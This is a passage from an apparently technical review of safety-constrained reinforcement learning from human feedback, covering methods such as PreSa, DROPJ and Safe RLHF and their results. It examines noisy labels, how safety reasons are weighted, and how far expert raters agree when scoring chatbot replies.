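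Choosing by uncertainty has a different drawback, because the runs the network is least certain about may also be hard for a person to judge. Lee and colleagues saw a sign of this when they let their simulated judge declare ties, and the uncertainty rules produced more ties than the others. Those rules still led to the best agents, but the simulated judge never made mistakes on close calls, as a person might.

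### Giving a simulated judge human errors

Researchers can deliberately make a simulated judge imperfect. Lee and colleagues built six versions for learning from preferences. One always picked the clip with the higher true reward, and the other five each had a single flaw. One chose partly at random, so it often got close pairs wrong, and another gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. Of the remaining three, one skipped pairs in which both clips were poor, one declared ties, and one gave more weight to the end of a clip than to its beginning.

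The two learning methods tested did fairly well when the judge's answers were correct, but often did poorly with the two judges that gave wrong answers. Skips and ties did not cause this problem, and on the four-legged robot they led to better results than a judge that always gave a definite answer. An interface that lets people decline to answer may therefore work better than one that forces a choice.

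For safety labels, the closest test is in TraCeS. Low and colleagues flipped a share of the labels at random and repeated four of the tasks with 1,000 labelled runs. The table gives the average cost, which should stay below 25:

| Task | No flipped labels | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, speed limit | 16.3 | 15.9 | 24.4 | 17.2 |
| One-legged robot, speed limit | 18.0 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 49.0 |
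| Four-legged robot between boundaries | 23.0 | 21.0 | 18.8 | 25.8 |
| Car between boundaries | 21.4 | 17.8 | 11.7 | 27.4 |

The researchers conclude that TraCeS withstands moderate noise. That holds for three of the four tasks with up to 10% of the labels wrong, partly because noisier labels made the agents more cautious and lowered their reward. The one-legged robot exceeded the limit with 5% of the labels wrong, though its results varied widely between seeds. With 20% wrong, the agents exceeded the limit on three of the four tasks.

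Random flips are also a gentle model of human error, because people don't make mistakes evenly. They confuse clips that look alike and overlook small details, such as a ball almost hidden behind a goalpost. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) compared random errors with errors concentrated on such cases. The study used three simulated robots, five runs per setting, and a learning method with a filter for wrong answers, which treats an answer as suspect if it contradicts the reward model's predictions.

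With 10% of the answers wrong, the concentrated errors did more damage than random ones in 83% of the comparisons. The worst kinds usually combined two conditions, such as clips that looked alike and a reward model that was already unsure about them. For a four-legged robot, the average score fell from 575 with random errors to 326 with errors of this kind, though both figures varied greatly between runs. With 40% of the answers wrong, a running robot scored 309 with random errors and almost zero with concentrated ones. The filter often didn't help. For each robot, at least one method without a filter did better in more than half of the cases.

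A filter of this kind could be worse for safety labels. When a judge first rejects an unfamiliar danger, the rejection contradicts the model's prediction, so the filter would tend to discard the label that matters most. None of these studies tested this.

Errors concentrated in certain comparisons can do less harm than random errors. Confusing two clips of nearly equal quality does little harm, because the reward model learns almost the same thing from either answer. Li, Kethireddy and Das saw this when a small vision-language model, a program that interprets images and text, judged a task in which a cart has to balance a pole. The model gave the wrong answer in 46% of the comparisons, mostly between similar images, and the agent still learned. With the same share of random errors, the agent failed completely. In a harder task with a robot arm and a football, a judge of the same kind and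 size was wrong about as often, and the agent did not learn.

The share of wrong answers is therefore a poor guide to how much harm a judge's errors will do. A simulated judge needs a realistic pattern of errors as well as a realistic rate, and researchers must first measure that pattern in people. The researchers name user studies as a next step, to find out how often non-experts make the simulated kinds of errors.

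## Safety labels alongside preferences in simulated driving

In RLSF and TraCeS, the judge says only whether behaviour was acceptable, and a formula supplies the reward for doing the task well. If nobody can write a formula for safety or for task performance, a person has to supply both signals. The obvious way is to show the judge two clips and ask which is better.

Suppose the clips show a U-turn. In clip A the car turns quickly and passes very close to another vehicle, and in clip B it waits for a gap and turns slowly. One judge prefers A because it is faster, and another prefers B because it is safer. The algorithm receives only each judge's choice, not whether speed or safety decided it.

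Judges can avoid this by answering two separate questions: which clip completes the turn better, and whether each clip is safe. Both judges can say that A completes the turn better and that only B is safe. The algorithm can then look for a turn that is nearly as quick as A and as safe as B. Judges using the method in the next section still make a single choice, but they also say whether safety was the reason for it.

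### Reward and cost in language models

The split between safety labels and preferences comes from work on chatbots. Developers commonly adjust a language model by having people compare pairs of its answers, training a reward model on their choices, and then training the language model to score highly on it. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) point out that these choices mix two standards, helpfulness and harmlessness. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a complete, well-organised answer is more helpful, but a refusal is less harmful.

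Their annotators therefore marked each response harmful or harmless against a list of 14 kinds of harm, then ranked the two responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model. The harmlessness rankings and harm labels trained a *cost model*, whose output $C(y)$ is higher for more harmful responses $y$.

The labels fix the zero point that comparisons leave open. The cost model treats each label as a comparison with an imaginary borderline response whose cost is zero:

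$$P(y \text{ labelled harmful}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-C(y)}}$$

If the annotators marked both responses harmless, training on the labels pushes both costs below zero. Zero then separates harmful responses from harmless ones, which makes a limit on cost meaningful.

Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost of zero or less, but this is hard to enforce in training, so they limited the average instead. In the second and third rounds of training, they required an average of −3 or lower to leave a margin. As in other constrained methods, the algorithm adjusts the weight on cost, called the multiplier, during training. Over the three rounds, the share of responses people judged harmful on a set of test prompts fell from 53% to 2.5%. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that the method does not formally guarantee that the trained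 model meets its constraint.

Dai and colleagues also tested whether annotators agree more when asked about helpfulness and safety separately. Annotators agreed 61.65% of the time when giving one overall preference, compared with 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when the questions were separate. If both answers were equally common, making chance agreement 50%, these rates correspond to kappas of about 0.23, 0.38 and 0.33. Separate questions increased agreement, but it remained low by the standards McHugh recommends.

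These annotators were also selected from about 200 applicants, and the 70 who stayed had matched the researchers' answers at least 90% of the time in a test. Even so, some found it hard at first to keep the two standards apart, and the team wrote two guides to explain them. Pictures make labelling harder. In *Safe RLHF-V*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that annotators looked at different parts of an image and labelled it inconsistently, so the researchers graded harm as minor, moderate or severe. A driving clip also has many parts to look at.

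### How PreSa uses the two answers

*Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026) extends separate judgments of task performance and safety to agents that move. Its method, PreSa (preference and safety alignment), uses pairs of recorded segments. A judge picks the segment that does the task better and labels each segment safe or unsafe. The judge does not choose which segment is safer, because such comparisons are scarce and expensive.

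PreSa also trains no reward or cost model, and instead adjusts the policy directly from the recordings and the judge's answers. Safe RLHF treats a chatbot's response as a single decision, but a car makes a long series of decisions, so errors in learned reward and cost models can build up over a drive. The agent does not act during PreSa's training.

Training begins by making a network imitate all the recorded segments, good and bad. The result is a *reference policy*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. As the policy $\pi$ then moves away from it, each segment $\sigma$ gets a score, shown here without its scaling factors:

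$$\psi(\sigma) = \sum_t \log \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

The score is positive if the policy has become more likely to take the actions in that segment and negative if it has become less likely.

The *preference loss* is $-\log P(A \succ B)$, where A is the segment the judge preferred and $P$ has the same form as in the method of Christiano and colleagues, except that the policy's scores, multiplied by a factor $\alpha$, replace the reward model's. Suppose each segment has 64 steps, $\alpha$ is 0.2, and the policy becomes 10% more likely to take each action in A while B is unchanged. The scaled score of A rises by $0.2 \times 64 \times \log 1.1 \approx 1.2$. If the predicted probability that the judge prefers A was 0.5, it rises to 0.77, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.26. The preference loss therefore trains the policy to favour whatever the judge thought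 did the task better, even if it was dangerous.

The *safety loss* uses the labels:

$$1 - \text{sigmoid}(y \times u), \qquad \text{sigmoid}(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $y$ is +1 for a segment the judge marked safe and −1 for one marked unsafe, and $u$ is the segment's scaled score minus the average over all segments. If $u$ is 2, the loss is 0.12 for a safe segment and 0.88 for an unsafe one. Training therefore makes the actions in safe segments more likely than average and those in unsafe segments less likely. Every step in a segment counts about equally, so PreSa, like RLSF, also pushes the policy away from harmless steps that share a segment with a dangerous one.

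Gong and colleagues read $\text{sigmoid}(y \times u)$ as the probability that the policy classifies a segment as the judge did. They require this probability to be at least $\delta$, which they set to 0.9 or 0.95 in their benchmark tests. The full objective is

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{\nu \ge 0}\ \Big[\text{preference loss} + \nu\,\big(\delta - \text{average probability of correct classification}\big)\Big]$$

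The multiplier $\nu$ works like the one in Safe RLHF. It grows while the policy classifies too few segments correctly, so the safety labels dominate training, and shrinks once the policy meets the requirement, so the preferences matter more.

The definition of a safe policy requires $\delta$ for every segment, but the objective requires it only on average. If the policy classifies 96 of 100 segments correctly with probability 0.99 and the other four with probability 0, the average is still 0.95. The policy could then strongly favour four kinds of behaviour that the judge had rejected.

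The $\delta$ of 0.95 describes how well the policy sorts recorded segments, not the share of drives that will be safe. Gong and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the policy will sort new segments from the same source about as well, and conclude that it will probably remain safe in use. But the proof covers segments like the recorded ones, and a new policy can reach situations that the recordings do not contain. In *Certified Safety Curation*, Haroon and Fleming (2026) count PreSa among several recent methods without a statistical guarantee.

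### Results with a simulated judge

Gong and colleagues first tested PreSa on 38 simulated tasks in which a program supplied the labels. For each task, the program compared 10,000 pairs of segments by total reward and marked a segment unsafe if its total cost exceeded a limit scaled to its length. The researchers divided each agent's average cost by the limit for the whole run, so a value above 1 means the agent exceeded the limit on average.

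PreSa stayed within the limit in 31 of the 38 tasks. A version of Safe RLHF adapted to these tasks did so in at most 12, though it usually earned more reward. Imitating only the safe segments kept within the limit in 21 tasks. Imitating only the recorded runs whose true total cost was within the limit matched PreSa's 31, but it requires knowing the true cost of every run. PreSa's average cost was 0.78 on the ten SafetyGym tasks in the paper's main table and 1.23 on all 21 SafetyGym tasks.

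One of the rival methods merged the two answers back into a single label, which was positive only if a segment was both safe and preferred. A slow, safe drive and a fast, reckless one therefore received the same negative label. The resulting agents stayed within the limit in 28 tasks but earned almost no reward in most of them.

Filtering out unsafe behaviour also failed. When the researchers removed every pair in which both segments were unsafe or the preferred one was, the average reward across eight tasks fell from 0.41 to 0.05 and the average cost rose from 0.81 to 1.77. They conclude that preferences between unsafe segments carry useful information about the task. The filter probably also removed much of the data, because in some tasks about 80% of the segments were unsafe under the strictest limit. Either way, a judge should still say which of two unsafe drives was better.

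On the same eight tasks, two agents stayed within the limit with 100 pairs, six with 500 and seven with 10,000. At the three to five seconds per comparison that Christiano and colleagues recorded, one person would need 25 to 42 minutes to make 500 comparisons, plus the time for 1,000 safety labels.

PreSa is sensitive to its settings, however. The researchers varied four of them one at a time on these eight tasks. The average cost was 0.81 with the values they chose, but above 1 with each of the 13 alternatives, ranging from 1.19 to 2.83. It is easy to find out which values work in a simulator with a known cost, but if only people can say whether a drive was safe, they have to judge another round of drives for every new setting.

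Judging segments instead of whole drives may also limit the method. Haroon and Fleming's agents were safe in two of 15 tasks when trained to imitate only safe segments, compared with 12 when trained to imitate whole safe runs. The labels in both cases were computed from the true cost. A car accelerating towards a junction can look safe for three seconds even if it is about to crash, so a set of safe segments can include the beginnings of accidents. PreSa also learns from the unsafe segments, which should help, but its judge still sees only the segment.

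### Wrong labels and wrong preferences

To imitate careless judges, Gong and colleagues reversed a random share of the safety labels in four tasks, and in a separate test a random share of the preferences. The table gives PreSa's average cost, which should stay below 1:

| Task | No errors | 10% of labels wrong | 20% of labels wrong | 30% of labels wrong | 30% of preferences wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
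| Ball, run | 0.09 | 0.37 | 0.92 | 1.49 | 0.06 |
| Ball, circle | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Drone, run | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Drone, circle | 0.72 | 0.92 | 1.20 | 1.41 | 0.40 |

Wrong preferences reduced the reward, from 0.54 to 0.18 in the drone's circling task, but did not make any agent exceed the limit. Wrong safety labels made agents less safe, and two of the four agents exceeded the limit when 30% of the labels were reversed. A project with little time for checking should therefore check the safety labels first.

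Gong and colleagues say that PreSa consistently beat the other methods under noise, but their results do not quite support this. With 30% of the labels wrong, the method that merges the two answers stayed within the limit in the ball's running task, where PreSa did not. It also earned more reward than PreSa in the drone's running task, where both stayed within the limit. The label errors were random, whereas people's mistakes tend to cluster on particular kinds of clip.

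### People judging simulated drives

For the test with people, Gong and colleagues used a simple driving simulator called Highway and two tasks, crossing an intersection and making a U-turn. In both, the car had to reach its destination as fast as possible without a collision. To get varied behaviour, they trained policies with different cost functions, saved them at several stages of training, and drew pairs of segments from their drives.

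A person watched each pair of segments and judged which completed the task better, whether each was safe, and which was better overall, considering both the task and safety. The researchers collected each kind of feedback in a separate run and reshuffled the segments each time to minimize the influence of one answer on the next. They used the overall preferences only to train a comparison agent that had no safety labels.

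People also scored the trained agents, because the researchers treated the true reward and cost as unavailable. Evaluators watched drives from all three methods in random order, without knowing which method produced each one. They judged whether each drive was safe and compared how well the agents completed the task. The paper reports 10 drives per method across three seeds, which probably means 30 drives per method in each task.

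| Method | Safe drives, intersection | Safe drives, U-turn | Task completion relative to PreSa, intersection | Task completion relative to PreSa, U-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreSa | 87% | 83% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Overall preferences only | 80% | 73% | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Safe RLHF, adapted | 70% | 55% | 0.92 | 0.82 |

On average, evaluators judged 85% of PreSa's drives safe, compared with 77% for the agent without safety labels and 63% for the adapted Safe RLHF.

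If each method had 60 drives in total, PreSa led the agent without safety labels by about five drives. Two equally good methods would differ by five or more about 30% of the time, so this result does not establish that separate safety labels helped. PreSa led Safe RLHF by about 13 drives, which is unlikely to be chance if the drives were independent. But the drives came from only three training runs per method and task, and drives by the same agent tend to resemble each other. If the 60 drives were independent, the 95% confidence interval for PreSa's safety rate would be about 74% to 92%.

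The comparison with overall preferences is also uneven, because PreSa received three answers for each pair, a preference and two safety labels, while the other agent received one. PreSa's lead could come from the extra information rather than from keeping the two standards apart. A fairer test would give both methods the same amount of the judge's time.

The paper leaves out most of what a reader needs to assess the judging. It does not say how many people labelled clips, how many pairs they saw, or whether more than one person judged the same clip, and it reports no measure of agreement. It describes the three questions but not the instructions, so it is unclear whether near misses counted as unsafe or only collisions did. It also does not explain how the evaluators' comparisons became the scores for task completion. The reported safety rate of 55% is impossible with one verdict on each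 of 30 drives, since 16 safe verdicts would give 53% and 17 would give 57%. It is possible with 60 verdicts, so two people may have evaluated each drive.

It is also unknown whether the evaluators had labelled the training clips themselves. If they had, the safety rates measure how well the agent learned their own standard. If not, an unsafe verdict could mean that the agent drove badly or that the evaluator was stricter than the labeller. The researchers could have told these cases apart by counting collisions, which a simulator can detect without a judge.

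The driving test shows that PreSa can learn from human labels. In the 38 benchmark tasks, a program applied the same limit to every segment, whereas a person has to decide what counts as unsafe. As with ReQueST, every seed used the same labels, so the test does not show how an agent would drive if a stricter person had judged the clips.

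## Preferences with a stated safety reason

PreSa keeps the judge's safety labels and preferences separate throughout training. DROPJ also collects the judge's answer on whether each clip is safe, but it combines the answers into one number per pair of clips and trains an ordinary reward model on that number. The J stands for "justification", the judge's reason for a choice. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) tested DROPJ on a driving game.

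### Reasons for single moves

The idea started in a small grid world. *How to Train Your Agent* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2022) extended PARENTING, in which an agent asks a person before it moves. The person picks one of two proposed moves and can warn that at least one of them leads to death. After a warning, the agent also asks about moves it had not proposed, to learn faster which directions are dangerous.

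In 1,000 simulated training runs, the agent died an average of 0.07 times per run with PARENTING, 0.04 times with warnings, and 0.02 times with warnings and the extra questions. The warnings alone raised the number of questions before a move from 26 to 31, and the extra questions brought it back to 26. Eight participants then each trained a small wheeled robot on the same grid in about five minutes. They used only the full method, so the evidence that warnings reduce deaths comes from the simulation.

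### Driving inside the world model

DROPJ applies the idea to clips of driving. The game is Car Racing, in which the player sees the car from above and the track changes every time. Driving onto the grass or the kerb counts as unsafe. The method has four steps:

1. The researchers played the game 600 times, mostly carefully but sometimes leaving the road on purpose. They trained a world model on the recordings.
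2. A person drove inside the world model with the arrow keys, for ten drives of about 30 seconds. They could head for the grass deliberately, because the car was imaginary.
3. The computer drew pairs of 20-step clips at random from these drives. The judge said whether each clip was safe. If both were, the judge also said which was better or called them equal. The answers trained a reward model.
4. The agent entered the real game. It tried out 15 action sequences in the world model, each 15 steps long, and followed the first four steps of the one with the highest predicted reward. Then it planned again.

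ReQueST needs a computer search to find clips worth judging, but the person who drives in step 2 of DROPJ already knows where the problems are.

Kazantzidis and colleagues count zero unsafe states in training, because the agent does not act in the real game until step 4. The count leaves out the researchers' trips onto the grass in step 1, which the world model needed. For real vehicles, they suggest using records of past failures or staged failures, such as a car stopping gently against foam barriers.

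### How the reason changes the label

Each pair of clips gets a label $\mu$ between 0 and 1, which measures how strongly the first clip is preferred. Two weights determine the label. In the main experiment, they were 1 for a safety reason and 0.75 for any other reason, such as covering more distance.

| First clip | Second clip | Judge's choice | Label $\mu$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | Not asked | 1 |
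| Unsafe | Safe | Not asked | 0 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Not asked | 0.5 |
| Safe | Safe | First | 0.75 |
| Safe | Safe | Second | 0.25 |
| Safe | Safe | Equal | 0.5 |

The reward model predicts the probability $P$ that the first clip wins, with the same formula as in the method of Christiano and colleagues. Training then minimises

$$-\big[\mu \log P + (1-\mu)\log(1-P)\big]$$

which is smallest when $P$ equals $\mu$. Suppose the reward model gives the first clip a total of 2 and the second a total of 1, so $P \approx 0.73$. If the judge preferred the first clip because it covered more distance, the label is 0.75. The prediction is already almost right, and training hardly changes the scores. If the judge marked the second clip unsafe, the label is 1, and training keeps pushing the scores apart. Even with a gap of 4, $P$ is 0.98 and still short of the target.

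The weight therefore sets the target gap between the two totals. A label of 0.75 trains the reward model toward a gap of $\log(0.75/0.25) \approx 1.1$, while a label of 1 trains it toward an ever larger gap. As a result, differences in speed stay small in the reward model, and differences in safety can grow large. DROPJ has no separate cost function or cost limit, so only this weighting keeps the agent from trading safety for distance.

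Kazantzidis and colleagues present a theorem that reward models trained this way prioritize safety over other goals. Their proof shows that a pair with a safety reason has a stronger effect on the model when the model's prediction is uncertain. The agent's driving also depends on how many pairs of each kind it has learned from and on how well the world model predicts.

The proof also does not cover pairs in which both clips are unsafe. These pairs are labelled 0.5, the same as two equally good drives, so a car that brushes the kerb is rated equal to one out in a field. The agent learns that both are bad only from pairs in which such driving loses to a safe clip. Gong and colleagues found that comparisons between unsafe segments were informative, but DROPJ, with a single safety reason, does not collect them. The instructions told the judge to skip a pair if one car was leaving the road and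 the other was returning to it.

### Safer, and slower

When both weights are 1, the labels are the same as in an ordinary comparison that allows ties. Under the instructions, the judge gave the same answers with or without a stated reason, so adding the reason changed only the labels of pairs in which both clips were safe. The agent becomes more careful because its other preferences count for less.

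*Safe Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Justifications*, an earlier conference paper by Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, gives results for 16 combinations of weights. The table shows the four with a safety weight of 1. The return is the game's own score, which the researchers used only for testing. It adds 10 points for each new patch of track and subtracts 1 for driving on the grass or kerb.

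| Weight for other reasons | Average return | Share of steps on grass or kerb |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1,986 | 0.2% |
| 0.75 | 2,097 | 0.0% |
| 0.9 | 2,034 | 1.1% |
| 1.0 | 2,423 | 6.3% |

Assuming the game subtracts a point for every step off the road, the agent with no extra weight on safety covered about 249 patches per drive, and the agent with a safety weight of 0.75 covered about 210. Staying on the road reduced its distance by about a sixth. The researchers saw it slow down for bends that the other agents took too fast. They recommend comparisons without reasons for a real race and comparisons with reasons for driving in a city centre.

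An ordinary reinforcement learning agent with access to the game's score reached about 2,800, but it spent roughly 50,000 steps on the grass while learning. Testing the 16 weight combinations also put the car on the grass for about 47,800 steps, if each agent drove ten test drives of 1,000 steps, as the researchers describe. The researchers had already chosen weights of 1 and 0.75 as sensible and ran the other combinations as a check.

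The differences in the main experiment are statistically significant. Between DROPJ and plain comparisons that allow ties, the p-value is 0.02 for time on the grass and 0.006 for the return. These tests use ten drives by the best agent from each method, so they don't show whether training new agents would produce the same gap.

### An hour of judging

Kazantzidis and colleagues also timed the judge. They compared DROPJ with ReQueST and with three simpler versions of their own method. The counts are the answers each method needed to produce its best agent:

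| Method | What the judge does | Answers | Seconds per answer | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReQueST | Labels single moments good, unsafe or neutral | 3,675 | 1.7 | 102 |
| DROS | The same, on clips a person drove | 2,205 | 1.7 | 61 |
| DROP | Picks the better clip | 500 | 7.1 | 59 |
| DROPe | Picks the better clip or calls them equal | 500 | 7.4 | 62 |
| DROPJ | Judges the safety of both clips, then picks if both are safe | 500 | 7.9 | 66 |

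Adding the reason took only half a second per pair, or about four minutes in all, because the judge never has to choose between clips when one is unsafe.

Learning from comparisons also made better use of the judge's time than learning from momentary labels. After 20 minutes of feedback, all three comparison methods earned considerably more reward than DROS. Only DROPJ was notably safer, and that took about 40 minutes.

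With ReQueST, the judge would have waited about four hours for the 75 clips used for the best agent, because the computer took over three minutes to construct each one. The five minutes of driving in step 2 replace that wait, and they also produced more varied clips by a standard measure of diversity. Whether this makes a better driver is less certain. In the conference paper, Kazantzidis and colleagues wrote that it significantly improved performance, but the July 2026 paper reports a p-value of 0.06 for the return and no difference in time on the grass.

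The 66 minutes do not include the time spent recording drives for the world model, because the method assumes those recordings already exist. If each recorded drive took 30 seconds, like a drive inside the world model, the 600 recordings took five hours, still far less than the 170 hours of human labour in the study by Rahtz and colleagues, though their 3D arena was harder to learn. The world model may need fewer than 600 recordings. With 25, DROPJ lost little of its return and stayed mostly on the road, whereas the results from plain comparisons got clearly worse. With ten, both methods failed.

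### A second judge

The agents in these comparisons learned from one person's answers. A second person then judged the same 600 pairs for DROPJ, so this is one of the few studies in the field to train an agent on two people's judgements of the same behaviour.

Both people skipped 172 of the pairs, often because the world model had drawn something impossible. Of the rest, 325 contained at least one unsafe clip and 103 did not:

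| | At least one unsafe clip | Both clips safe |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer | 287 | 75 |
| Different answers | 6 | 22 |
| Only one person answered | 32 | 6 |

The researchers calculate that the two people disagreed on 2% of the pairs with an unsafe clip and 23% of the others, excluding pairs that only one person answered. Counting those pairs as disagreements raises the rates to 12% and 27%. Many of the skipped pairs were borderline, such as a car that veered slightly towards the grass and corrected itself, so allowing skips removed many of the cases in which people's standards differ. Even so, the two agreed much more on safety than on quality.

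The second person treated most borderline clips as safe, while the first had marked them unsafe or skipped them. The agent trained on the second person's answers also never touched the grass in its test drives and earned almost the same return (2,086). But in this comparison of two people with one agent each, the more lenient answers led the agent to drive close to the edge of the road slightly more often.

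The researchers also deliberately put errors into the answers. When they changed 60% of the answers for pairs with two safe clips, DROPJ lost less return than the plain comparisons and stayed almost entirely on the road. These errors can only move a label between 0.25 and 0.75, while errors about safety switch it between 0 and 1. DROPJ tolerated up to about 10% safety errors and broke down beyond 15%.

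To catch such errors, Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest training several reward models on answers known to be correct. If a new answer contradicts the models' prediction, or the models disagree, the computer prompts the judge to check the answer again. This lets the judge confirm a new danger, which would be lost with a filter that discards such answers. The team tried this only afterwards, on answers they had corrupted themselves, and it easily found clear oversights.

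### Grass, potholes and other cars

The researchers then built a harder version of the game, with potholes that slow the car and other cars it can hit. The judge names the most serious problem in either clip, if there is one, and picks the better clip. If the left car hits a pothole and another car while the right car drives safely, the judge answers "car, right".

Each reason has its own weight, and the most serious reason in the pair determines the label. The researchers chose the order of seriousness and the weights. They proposed weighting a collision at least as much as a pothole, a pothole at least as much as grass, and grass at least as much as any ordinary reason.

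The earlier result held when there were potholes but no other cars. The agent with a weight of 0.75 for ordinary reasons and 1 for both dangers spent less time on the grass and in potholes than the agent with all weights at 1. It also earned a higher return, because the other agent kept getting stuck.

When the researchers added cars, the advantage disappeared. The table compares four settings with an agent whose weights were all 1:

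| Ordinary reasons | Grass | Potholes | Cars | Change in the agent's driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Fewer collisions with cars, more grass and potholes |
| 1 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | Almost no grass, more potholes and collisions |
| 1 | 0.98 | 1 | 1 | No collisions and very few potholes, more grass |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.98 | Almost no grass, more collisions and slightly more potholes |

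The researchers attribute the result in the first row to the agent losing some of its early warnings when ordinary preferences were given less weight. The judge had marked down clips in which the car was heading for an obstacle without reaching it, and these counted as ordinary preferences because nothing unsafe had happened yet. With 20-step clips, a safety label covers only the accident itself, while an ordinary preference can also cover the approach.

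In the last row, the weight on potholes had not changed, but the agent hit more of them because the other cars were pushing it into them. Kazantzidis and colleagues call this the carry-over effect and advise setting the weights carefully when one danger can lead to another.

Even lowering a weight from 1 to 0.98 has a large effect, because a gap of about 3.9 between the two clips fits a label of 0.98, but no finite gap fits a label of 1. The weights are therefore hard to interpret as measures of how much worse one danger is than another. The last three settings also give ordinary reasons a higher weight than at least one danger, contrary to the order the researchers had proposed.

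The harder game also took more of the judge's time. With potholes and cars, the judge answered 1,500 questions at about nine seconds each, which took nearly four hours.

### Who supplies the reasons

The judge in these experiments chose from a list of dangers that the researchers had written, and the instructions gave the right answer for most situations. The game can detect grass, potholes and collisions without a judge, and the researchers used this to measure the agents' safety, so the results have a firmer basis than those of PreSa's driving test, where people scored the drives. Automatic detection also means that the judge, as in the 3D arena, mostly passed on a rule the researchers had already fixed, except in borderline cases such as a car with one wheel near the kerb.

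A preference based on a danger missing from the list would get the wrong weight. For example, if a pedestrian stepped onto the track, a judge who preferred the clip in which the car kept its distance could only give an ordinary reason. With the weights from the main experiment, that preference would be labelled 0.75, the same as a preference for a clip in which the car drove a little further.

The agent still drove well when the researchers changed the colour of either the grass or the road, but much worse when they changed both. They think the reward model had learned to reward staying on grey and avoiding green.

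The researchers hope that common tasks will eventually have standard weights, which operators could adjust. They also suggest letting an optimisation algorithm find the weights, but someone would first have to specify the trade-off between grass and collisions.

Other researchers let people give their reasons in words, so a judge can write "too close to the pedestrian" even if no predefined list of reasons mentions pedestrians. Hwang et al. (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, train a reward model to tie each preference to the stated reason. They report up to 1.5 times the reward accuracy of earlier methods when conditions change, and up to twice the performance on new tasks.

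## Experts who disagree about the safety of chatbot replies

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) found that three psychiatrists who rated chatbot replies to people in distress agreed least on the factors closest to safety. By contrast, the two people who judged the same imagined drives for DROPJ agreed far more often on what was unsafe than on which of two safe drives was better.

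Developers use ratings like these to train reward models and safety classifiers, which sort replies into safe and unsafe. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how more than 170 clinicians helped with this work, for example by writing ideal replies or rating the safety of the chatbot's own. The clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. That range corresponds to a kappa, or agreement corrected for chance, of 0.42 to 0.54 if half the replies were desirable, but only 0.09 to 0.28 if 80% were. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) notes that a 2022 project that trained a language model on rankings by 40 contractors also reported its agreement, 72% to 77%, without correcting for chance.

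### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

Jafari and colleagues invented 90 messages that a user might send to a chatbot. The messages covered ten risks, such as a reply that supports suicidal thoughts, goes along with a delusion, or scolds someone for behaviour caused by ADHD. For each risk, they varied the severity of the problem and how openly the user described it, with three levels of each. A heavy drinker might only hint at his new evening routine, or say outright that he was drinking far more than before. Four language models (GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2) each answered all the messages, which gave 360 replies.

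The raters were three certified psychiatrists with 4, 13 and 8 years of clinical experience. Rater A worked with children and adolescents, Rater B with adults, and Rater C with both. Rater C also described a cultural approach to psychiatry. The researchers chose them to represent different specialties, approaches and patients.

The psychiatrists scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, with a written description for every level. Two factors were the severity and likelihood of possible harm. The others were correctness, relevance, active listening, empathy, boundaries, and practical encouragement. The boundaries factor covered how clearly a reply conveyed the chatbot's limits and advised professional help when needed. On every factor, 5 was the best score, so a 5 for severity meant no foreseeable harm.

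The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes together going through the scales, rating practice examples and discussing where they differed. Each then rated all 360 replies alone, without knowing which model had written them. This produced 8,640 ratings. Afterwards the researchers interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes.

### Agreement factor by factor

The table gives the ICC for a single psychiatrist and for the average of all three, followed by each psychiatrist's mean score.

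| Factor | ICC, one rater | ICC, average of three | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries | 0.087 | 0.223 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 0.435 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
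| Practical encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Every single-rater figure is well within the range that Koo and Li call poor. The two harm factors may have low ICCs partly because the psychiatrists considered most replies nearly harmless, and the ICC drops when the rated items are similar.

Jafari and colleagues also report an ICC of 0.269 for all factors together. This probably overstates agreement, because pooling the factors counts a general tendency to score relevance higher than boundaries as agreement. The eight separate ICCs average 0.21.

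Rater C gave 332 of the 360 replies (92%) a 2 on boundaries. The paper stresses that Rater C gave a 2 in 163 of the 170 cases (96%) where Rater A gave a 4. But Rater C gave 2s so often that about 157 such cases would be expected even if the two psychiatrists' scores were unrelated.

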